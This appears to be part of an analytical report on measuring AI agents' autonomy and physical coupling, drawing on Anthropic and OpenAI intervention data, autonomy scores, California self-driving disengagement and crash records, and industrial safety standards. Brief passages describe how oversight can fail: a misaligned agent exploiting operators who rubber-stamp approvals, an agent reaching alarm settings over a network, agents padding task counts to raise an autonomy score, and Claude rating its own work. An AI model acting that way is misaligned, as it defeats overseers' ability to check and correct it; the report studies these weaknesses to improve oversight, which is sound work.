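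Anthropic believes that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting a setting they never liked. The average rates of automatic approval and interruption can also rise together even if different users are responsible for each. Software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because a user can run the program and see whether it works.

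Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Counting every interruption as a caught error would therefore overestimate both the agent's mistakes and the user's vigilance.

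Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation. These pauses let people influence the work, but they aren't included in a count of interruptions. A developer could also lower an agent's measured autonomy by training it to ask more questions, without changing what it has permission to do.

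A changing mix of users can change the averages even if nobody changes their habits. If existing users interrupt 9% of turns, and an equal number of equally active beginners join who interrupt 5%, the overall rate falls to 7%. Following the same people over time would solve this problem. Breaking the figures down by users' level of experience, as Anthropic does, partly solves it.

Looking at interventions together with results is better still. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If success had fallen, the same drop in interventions would have suggested neglect. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one company's employees and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

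### Agents built by other companies

Anthropic can follow a whole session only in its own products. For agents that its customers build, it sees separate requests to the model and cannot reliably join them into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

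The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone, though some may have been simulated. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The overall 73% therefore overstates human involvement in the jobs where agents are most independent.

Sampling by tool call also gives an agent that edits files 500 times in one project the same weight as 500 agents that each send one email. The percentages describe the volume of agent activity, so a survey of companies that use agents could give quite different ones.

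*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025. Of these, 86 had a system in production or a pilot, and 60 of those answered a question about how many steps the system takes before a person intervenes. They reported at most ten steps for 68% of the systems and fewer than five for 47%. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that these limits are deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows whose structure people had laid out in advance, and the teams said they gave up some capability in return for control.

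The 68% is based on only 60 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way even if the sample were random. Pan and colleagues recruited through a summit, an online course and their professional networks, so the sample wasn't random, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a good deal since 2025.

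A limit on steps is hard to interpret without knowing what a step can do. The water-works agent makes about 33 tool calls per approval, well above ten. If only changes to the pump and valve are counted, it makes five per approval and looks like one of the cautious majority. Some interviewed teams restricted their agents to reading data and proposing fixes, so even a long run without human intervention could not alter anything.

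Survey questions about autonomy also have to distinguish what people do with their tools from what the tools allow. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied 11 teams in a software organisation, where 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. The question did not cover whether respondents used these abilities or how closely they supervised the agent, so the result is almost no evidence of how autonomously the agents worked in practice.

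### From counts to a score

Several researchers have tried to turn interventions into a single number. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) lists earlier attempts, including one by Meakin from 2021. Meakin's measure relies on a ratio, calculated by subtracting the number of interactions with a supervisor from the number of changes a system makes to its surroundings, then dividing the result by the number of changes. For the water works, this ratio is (30 − 6)/30, or 0.8.

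Pittman wants a measure that outsiders can use without access to logs, for example when they encounter an unknown drone. He proposes comparing a machine's observed actions with a table of what a human would do, and counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. More edits would mean a higher level of autonomy. Pittman has not tested the idea, and it has an obvious weakness because it measures how differently the machine behaves from a human, not whether a human is controlling it. It would give a low score to software that drove exactly like a careful person and a high score to a car that a person steered erratically by remote control.

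Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, offer a more developed score for agents that manage supply chains. It has two parts. The Initiative Rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created itself instead of receiving them from someone else. The Consultation Rate (CR) is the share of tasks on which it consulted a person or another system. The two combine into an Autonomy Score:

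AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and an organisation can choose them to suit its work.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score on the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order stock without knowing future demand. A language model played all four roles. In each run, the researchers gave one player one of five instructions, ranging from letting the user make every decision to working with no user, while the other three players kept the middle setting. They ran each of the 20 combinations of instruction and role 12 times, for a total of 240 runs.

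Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the factory and wholesaler were not statistically significant. The two significant results are fairly weak, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.018. Neither would pass the strictest common correction for testing four roles, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Trumpler and colleagues also describe the link between autonomy and cost as weak, and conclude that autonomy is separate from capability.

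That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for it, because a score that measured nothing would also have a weak link to cost. It would be more telling if instructions to involve the user reliably lowered the score. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top, with an average of 0.83, and Trumpler and colleagues take the narrow range as a sign that their setup was not very sensitive. The simulated user also approved every request automatically, which kept the experiment consistent but meant that consultation could not prevent bad orders.

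One difficulty with the formula is that it can give the same score to agents that behave very differently. With equal weights, an agent that creates none of its own tasks and never consults anyone scores 0.5, as does an agent that creates all its tasks and consults someone about each of them.

The score also depends on what counts as a task. Suppose the water-works agent chooses all its own tasks, so its Initiative Rate is 1. If each of the 30 daily changes is a task and six need approval, the Consultation Rate is 0.2 and the Autonomy Score is 0.90. If each of its 200 tool calls is a task, the Consultation Rate is 0.03 and the score is 0.985. In the beer game, the agents could split their goals into any number of smaller tasks, so an agent could raise its score simply by listing more of them.

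### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels describe the user's role, propose measuring how much help an agent needs during testing. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent works on a set of tasks while a person or another AI agent stands by as the user. The tester chooses a success rate that the agent must reach. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches the target it is at level 5. If it fails, the user gives the approvals and refusals typical of level 4, then the advice typical of level 3, and so on down the levels. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the target.

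Feng and colleagues sketch this procedure but report no results. They acknowledge that it could be expensive, since an agent at level 1 would need five rounds, and suggest starting at the level the tester expects.

The choice of target would greatly affect the level. Imagine an agent that completes 60% of its tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with advice. It is at level 5 if the target is 50%, level 4 if it is 70% and level 3 if it is 90%. A certificate that gave only the level would not show how much it depended on the target.

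The test also partly measures capability, which the scale was meant to exclude. A better model usually needs less help, so it would tend to reach a higher level even if its developer didn't change when it asks for approval. Design still has some effect, because an agent that can't continue without permission would get stuck in the first round. The result therefore mixes what the agent can do alone with what its design allows. Reporting the success rate at every level of help would be more useful for a risk assessment, because it would show how much the person adds.

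### How AI companies measure their own research

AI companies are applying similar measures to their own research, where more autonomous agents could speed up the development of more capable ones. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, though none was at AL5.

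According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 internal messages and documents and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

The headline figure depends on the boundary between AL3 ("close direction") and AL4 ("supervision"). At least 64% of the work was at AL3. If the rater had placed a tenth of that work one level higher, the share of work led by Claude would have risen from 26% to over 32%. Small rating errors like this can't explain a jump from under 1% to 26%, but a fairly modest change in how people worked could have moved many tasks across the boundary at once.

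Another concern is that Claude is rating Claude, which could bias the index in either direction. The index would be too low if Claude overcounted human involvement, as it did in the February study, and too high if it overrated its own work. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, measures autonomy in much the same way, by asking Claude questions about transcripts (Anthropic, 2026).

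Anthropic checked one part of its June study against an independent source, automatic records of code changes. These records showed changes in over 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or changing code. No similar records show who made a decision or who led a task, so the best check on those judgements would be for people to rate a random sample themselves. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

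OpenAI counts interventions more directly. Over the six months before its September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded uncertain ones. The finding is a useful corrective to time horizons because many of these successes don't show what agents can do alone.

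Agents can need help in a larger share of long tasks than short ones even if they don't become less reliable as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a 12% chance of needing help in each hour's worth of work would need help at least once in 54% of six-hour tasks. The share of tasks that need help also doesn't distinguish a task with one short hint from a task with 20 corrections.

The kind of help matters too. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each task they had worked on with AI agents. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, human intervention resolved the difficulty in 76%, and agents recovered alone in 23%. In most cases people added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took over in only 0.7%. These figures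 rely on memory and cover only tasks that ran into trouble, but they suggest that counting only takeovers would make agents look almost independent when they still relied on people to resolve most difficulties.

Much of the supervision inside these companies no longer involves a person. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked all their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these went to people. The blocks limit what agents can do but are not human interventions, so a company with a very active safety system could still have a human intervention count close to zero.

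### Reviews that come later and approvals that nobody reads

Session records can miss people who check the work afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck. An agent might finish a program without any intervention, and a colleague might then spend an hour reading it before anyone uses it. Anthropic's 73% figure for its customers may be too high for involvement that was visible at the time of each call, but it also leaves out any later review that Anthropic couldn't see.

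Whether later review should count as human intervention depends on what the agent does. A reviewer can reject an agent's bad code before it causes harm, but when an agent controls a waterworks, an operator who reads the log the next morning can only learn about harm that has already happened.

Approving requests without reading them, as in the earlier water-works example, has the opposite effect and makes oversight look stronger than it is. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about agents that rely on approval, and worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a user who had stopped paying attention. Measures of intervention can even improve when reviews become less careful. If the water-works operator cuts each review from ten minutes to one by no longer reading the requests, the attention demand falls to 1/240 and the fan-out, the number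 of plants one person could run on paper, rises from 24 to 240.

The number of refusals doesn't show whether the operator is supervising the agent either. If the operator approves 2,190 changes a year and refuses none, the agent may be excellent, or the operator may be approving whatever it requests. One way to find out is to occasionally insert a request for a clearly wrong setting, with the valve disconnected from that request so that approving it has no effect. An operator who catches 19 out of 20 of these requests is supervising the agent and one who catches two is not, though an ordinary log would show the same six approvals a day for both.

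## What self-driving cars show about intervention counts

When a person interrupts an AI agent, the log seldom shows what would have happened otherwise. Data on self-driving cars comes closer to showing this. From 2014, California required companies testing them there to report how often a person took over. The companies also had to report crashes, so researchers can look for a link between an autonomy indicator and physical harm. The takeover count turned out to be a poor guide, and California abolished the requirement to report it in April 2026. Crash records are far more informative, but only one company publishes the mileage needed to make full use of them.

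### California's disengagement reports

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations required companies to report their "disengagements" once a year. In a test car with a driver, a disengagement meant that the autonomous mode was turned off because the technology had failed or because the driver had to take control immediately for safety. The company had to describe the circumstances and say whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. It also had to report each car's autonomous miles on public roads.

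The usual figure is miles driven per disengagement. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, drove 831,040 miles in 2019 and reported 68 disengagements, or one every 12,221 miles. The figures below come from press accounts in Insurance Journal (2018), Automotive Fleet and The Robot Report, and from two web pages, techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* and thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*.

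| Reporting year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | 5,596 |
| 2017 | Cruise | 1,214 |
| 2018 | Waymo | More than 11,000 |
| 2018 | Apple | About 1.15 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 12,221 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |

Waymo's figure for 2018 is nearly 10,000 times Apple's. The gap probably reflects what each company chose to report as well as how its cars drove. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the statistic messy because different teams report different things. Apple had urged the state to amend or clarify its position on disengagements.

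The test driver decides in a moment whether to take over, and the company later decides whether safety required it. Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles and its driver takes over 100 times. If the company reports every takeover, the car averages 1,000 miles per reported takeover. If the company concludes that the car would have coped in 90 of those cases and reports only the other 10, the average is 10,000 miles. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* on its 2026 changes describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, but the rule's wording covered only failures and takeovers that safety required.

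Where a company tests its cars affects its disengagement rate as much as how it reports disengagements. Kyle Vogt of Cruise wrote in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. A car that disengages every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 in the suburbs would average about 1,900 miles per disengagement if it split its mileage equally between them, but about 6,900 if it drove only a tenth of its miles in the city. A company that looks for difficult situations so that it can improve how its cars handle them will therefore report worse figures than one that avoids them.

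Waymo and Cruise both rejected disengagements as a measure, according to Claims Journal (2020), although they had some of the best figures. Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. The DMV also said the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

### Why the reports are hard to test against crashes

A direct test would compare companies' disengagement rates with their later crash rates. But test drivers prevent some crashes by taking over, so a supervised car's crash record reflects both the car and the driver. Disengagement figures are mostly unavailable once the driver is gone, because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state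 between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together logged only about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The case shows that a company's miles per disengagement can improve for years without revealing how its cars behave after a collision or how candid the company will be about it. One crash can't establish that the measure has no predictive value.

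### What California requires now

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that replace the annual disengagement report with several more specific reports. Under the DMV's order, the new reporting requirements start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August if they took effect on adoption.

- **System failures.** Companies report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
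- **Immobilisations.** These are stops in a traffic lane by a driverless car that cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it. The report gives the length of the stop and whether the car blocked emergency vehicles.
- **Hard braking in tests.** The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
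- **Miles driven.** Companies report autonomous miles every month, with separate totals for tests with and without a driver.

Companies must also send the state their federal crash reports, whichever permit they hold, and any notice from a police officer who sees one of their cars break a traffic law. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that robotaxis are still subject to separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

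Companies must report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened without the takeover. This removes one way of lowering the count, but companies still have some discretion. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The braking rule leaves less room for argument, because sensors can measure deceleration and nobody has to decide whether the driver was right to worry. However, it doesn't distinguish mistakes from good driving, such as a hard stop for a child in the road.

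### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The alternative to counting interventions is to count the harm itself. The difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND showed in 2016. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To have confidence C that the true rate is below r, a fleet must drive so far without a death that this chance falls to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

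n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. Their calculation used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a 2022 rate of 1.34, which would make n about 224 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But the formula assumes no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The Assembly's briefing counts two deaths in crashes that companies have reported nationwide since 2021, but doesn't identify whose cars were involved. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, some of which it no longer uses.

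Crashes with injuries provide evidence much sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 of these crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. A fleet that drove 800,000 miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than theirs.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Two comparisons published in 2026 cover many driverless miles. Waymo made one, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, presented the other in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag reports more counts from the IIHS study.

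| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals are calculated from crash counts of about three, 183 and 64, using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events. They account only for chance in the driverless figures, not for errors in the human baseline.

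Waymo builds that baseline from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

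The reductions vary widely by type of crash. At average human rates, Waymo's mileage would have produced 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but its cars had 15. It would also have produced 93 injury crashes with pedestrians, and there were seven. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times one hit them (95% interval for the ratio: 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

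Waymo's methods have passed peer review. Its latest journal study by crash type covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. Insurance claims, which are records from outside the company, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

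### Objections and replies

Streetsblog USA (2026) covered the IIHS study under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat it and still be worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Claims data partly address the objection. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features.

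A subtler problem is that robotaxis often travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that the driverless car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes in the comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury count by the same factor of 1.56 would leave a reduction of about 72%. Whether to make this correction depends on the question, because empty cars do injure fewer people per mile. A city that wants to know how safely robotaxis carry passengers should make it.

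The IIHS comparison also relies on judgement. Companies must report minor scrapes that a person would never take to the police, so IIHS researchers decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes. Jang had a language model apply a similar standard, and it kept 27%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the overall reduction would fall from 68% to about 61%.

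The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, 76% fewer in Phoenix and 4% more in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the average human rate, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are police-reportable. In Waymo's own data, which count injuries instead, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five areas, at 90%.

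IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Even this independent study depends on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Without mileage data from the other companies, nobody can calculate how often their driverless cars crash.

### The people a driverless car consults

A car with an empty driver's seat may still have people helping it. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal but does not drive. Under the SAE levels, a car that gets only remote assistance can still count as driverless because it does all its own driving, even though it sometimes relies on a person.

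Companies rarely publish how often their cars receive remote assistance. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars received it about every four to five miles. Vogt, by then its chief executive, said the cars were being assisted 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving, and that they often asked for help early and solved the problem before anyone responded. Three years earlier, Cruise had reported 28,520 miles per disengagement. Together, the two figures show that a car can seem almost independent by one count of human involvement and need help several times an hour by another. They don't show that the cars got worse, because they cover different years and different kinds of help.

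California now requires companies to describe how they assign requests for help and decide how many assistants they need, but none of the monthly reports on test cars has to include how often the cars make these requests. Federal crash data are unclear on this point too. Jang found that for a driverless crash, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would return 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

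An average rate of requests would also not show how high the rate gets in the worst hours. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A company that staffs its control room for a normal evening will have too few people when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Many of the San Francisco stops might not count as immobilisations under the new rules, because the cars eventually finished their trips.

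### What carries over to AI agents

Intervention counts for AI agents have the same weaknesses as the disengagement reports. The company that runs an agent usually decides which interventions to log, and a change in the mix of tasks can affect the count as much as a change in the agent. California's braking rule suggests a partial remedy of recording events that meet a fixed physical or digital threshold, whether or not anyone intervened. For an agent, these events might be payments above a certain sum or deletions of more than 100 files.

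Exposure is harder to measure for AI agents than for self-driving cars, where it can be counted in miles. Miles vary in risk. In Waymo's baseline, human drivers in San Francisco are involved in over three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. But crash rates can be adjusted for location, and police records provide a human comparison. Agents' work has no common unit, since one task might be renaming a file and another rewriting a payroll system, and few employers keep comparable records of their staff's mistakes.

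Jang's method doesn't need exposure data because it compares the mix of crash types instead of their rate. Researchers could similarly ask whether data deletion makes up a larger share of reported incidents for agents than for people. This would show how agents' failures differ from people's, but not whether agents fail more often.

Narrow agents that repeat one kind of action are the exception, because their actions can be counted as miles are for cars. The agent at the invented water works makes 30 changes a day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 10,000 is dangerous, it would need to make about 30,000 changes in a row without a dangerous one, which would take 2.7 years. Switching to a new model would make much of that record irrelevant. Running the same agent at 100 plants would produce 30,000 changes in ten days, but the calculation assumes that failures are independent.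 If all the copies would misread the same rare storm, ten dry days would not reveal the problem.

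## How closely one AI system is tied to physical equipment

All driving software is tied to the physical world in much the same way. It steers and brakes a vehicle weighing a tonne or more, and a mistake can injure someone within seconds. AI agents vary far more. One may only read a pressure gauge, while another opens valves at 50 sites. A count of physical tools in a public registry does not show this difference, and tests with household robots reveal little about it because those robots can't do much damage. To measure physical coupling, a reviewer has to examine how an individual system is connected to its equipment. Safety engineers have measured some parts of that connection for decades.

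### Six parts of coupling

The direction of the connection is the easiest part to establish. Some systems only read data, and others advise a person who decides what to do. Others write settings that take effect once a person approves them. The closest connection is closed-loop control, in which the system reads the result of its last command and issues the next one without a person in between.

The other five parts describe what a wrong command could do and what might stop it. The table applies all six parts to the invented water works. It uses one more made-up figure, a net inflow to the tank of 3 cubic metres of water a minute at the worst setting.

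| Part | What to record | The water-works agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reads, advises, writes with approval or controls alone | Writes alone 24 times a day and with approval six times |
| Energy or material | The most that a wrong command can move or release | 3 cubic metres of water a minute |
| Time to damage | The shortest time from a wrong command to harm | 40 minutes |
| Reversibility | The time and cost of restoring the earlier state | Hours to drain the site, weeks to replace flooded electrics |
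| Sites reached at once | How many places one error can affect | One |
| Independent protection | Safeguards that work even if the AI fails | A hard-wired float switch |

Equipment can rate high on one of these parts and low on another. For example, a laboratory laser can ruin a sample in a millisecond and harm nothing else, whereas a reservoir gate may take an hour to open and then flood a valley. Reversibility is especially hard to quantify because repair time and repair cost do not make sense as measures of an injury.

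The number of sites an AI system controls can matter more than anything at a single site. If the same agent runs 100 water plants, a faulty software update could make it choose the wrong setting at all of them. If the tanks overflow after 40 minutes, an operator who needs ten minutes per plant can correct only four in time. Waymo's control room staff faced a milder version of this problem when a power cut stopped the company's cars across San Francisco.

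### Process safety time

Engineers call the time to damage the "process safety time". *Process Safety Time*, from the equipment users' association EEMUA, follows the definition in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The period runs from when the process or its control system fails until the hazardous event occurs, assuming that no safety function intervenes. A safety function is an automatic action that makes the plant safe, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full.

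IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, both require a safety function to respond within the process safety time, according to the IET webinar *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026). Valves and sensors can slow down with wear or fouling, so Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, advises designers to leave enough margin for the function to be fast enough at the end of its working life.

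A safeguard usually has less than the full process safety time, because it can't start until something triggers it. If the high-level alarm at the water works sounds when the tank has filled three-quarters of the way to overflowing, 30 of the 40 minutes have passed. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a page on an engineers' forum, recommends using only half of the remaining time, since the estimate is uncertain. That would leave the operator five minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and stop the pump, which is feasible from the control room but not from home.

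Process safety time is probably the most useful single measure of physical coupling. It has a standard definition, and engineers at many plants have already estimated it, but it varies within a plant by hazard and starting condition. Under EEMUA's definition, safety systems must be fast enough for the worst case, so a tank that is often nearly full needs a figure shorter than 40 minutes.

### Layers of protection and integrity levels

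Industrial plants rarely depend on one safeguard. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* shows the layers that IEC 61511 distinguishes, from process design and ordinary controls, through alarms, operators, automatic safety systems and mechanical devices, to the emergency response of the plant and the surrounding community. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur and multiply that rate by each layer's chance of failing to stop it.

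IEC 61508 grades automatic safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 function fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and each further level, up to SIL 4, cuts the chance of failure by another factor of ten. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits people with less risk reduction, at most a factor of ten for an operator's response to a low-integrity safety alarm.

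At the 99.9% accuracy assumed earlier, the water-works agent makes about 11 wrong changes a year. Suppose one of these each year would overflow the tank if nothing stopped it. With a float switch that fails one time in 50, the tank would overflow about once in 50 years. Adding an alarm that gets the operator to stop the pump nine times out of ten would reduce this to about once in 500 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, explains that a safety system must share no sensors, logic or final elements (the devices that act, such as valves) with the control system. If the water-works alarm uses the same level sensor as the agent, a stuck sensor could both mislead the agent and keep the alarm from sounding, so the alarm would add no protection against that fault. An agent that can run code creates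 another shared weakness, because it might reach the alarm's settings through the network. It has no such route to a float switch without software, though the switch also needs its own way to stop the pump.

Applying layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to even one tank takes a good deal of judgement. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* recounts that a task group set up afterwards suggested LOPA as a more consistent way of deciding how reliable protection against overfilling needs to be. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has an appendix of more than 40 pages on applying it to the overflow of a storage tank.

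One problem with using these grades to measure an AI system's coupling is that the failure probabilities above apply only to safety functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. If the float switch had to stop all 11 of the agent's yearly mistakes from flooding the tank, IEC 61508 would grade it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. An unreliable agent can therefore subject a safeguard to conditions that engineers did not choose it for, even if nobody changes the safeguard.

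A high safety integrity level (SIL) can indicate either danger or safety. Engineers require SIL 3 protection where the remaining hazard is severe, so a list of plants with SIL 3 functions is partly a list of dangerous plants. A reviewer should separately record the level the hazard requires and the level the installed protection achieves, then compare the two.

### Comparing unattended time with time to damage

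The water works shows why risk assessors need to consider autonomy and coupling together. The agent runs for 230 minutes between the operator's reviews, and a wrong setting overflows the tank in 40 minutes. If the float switch fails, a mistake in the first 190 minutes causes a flood before the next review starts. That covers 83% of mistakes (190/230) if they are equally likely at any moment.

That percentage is an illustration, not a published index. It applies only if the operator finds and corrects the mistake as soon as the review begins, which is an optimistic assumption if the operator has stopped reading the requests.

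Another invented plant has the same agent and the same four-hour review schedule, but its larger tank takes ten hours to overflow, so no mistake would cause a flood before the next review. At a different invented plant, an agent controls a burner that can wreck a boiler in five minutes, and an operator checks it every half hour. A mistake in the first 25 minutes after a check does its damage before the next one, and those 25 minutes are again 83% of the interval. The boiler agent has much less autonomy than the first water-works agent, at least when measured by unattended time, but people have the same chance of catching its mistakes in time.

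The volume of water spilled measures the severity. If a wrong setting were made just after a review, the operator would not return for 230 minutes. The first 40 minutes would cause no damage, but water would then spill at 3 cubic metres a minute for 190 minutes, for a total of 570 cubic metres. If the operator returned after 115 minutes, the largest spill would be 225 cubic metres. Halving the unattended time would cut the worst spill by 61%, more than half, because the first 40 minutes are harmless in either case.

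### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy

Some researchers have tried to grade an AI system's physical reach without an engineering study. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose "efficacy" as one of four dimensions of an agent, separate from its autonomy. They assess efficacy by combining the agent's causal impact with the kind of environment it acts in.

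A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people who interpret or carry out its outputs. In a physical environment, the agent acts on material things directly. The matrix grades each combination from E.0 to E.5.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
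|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
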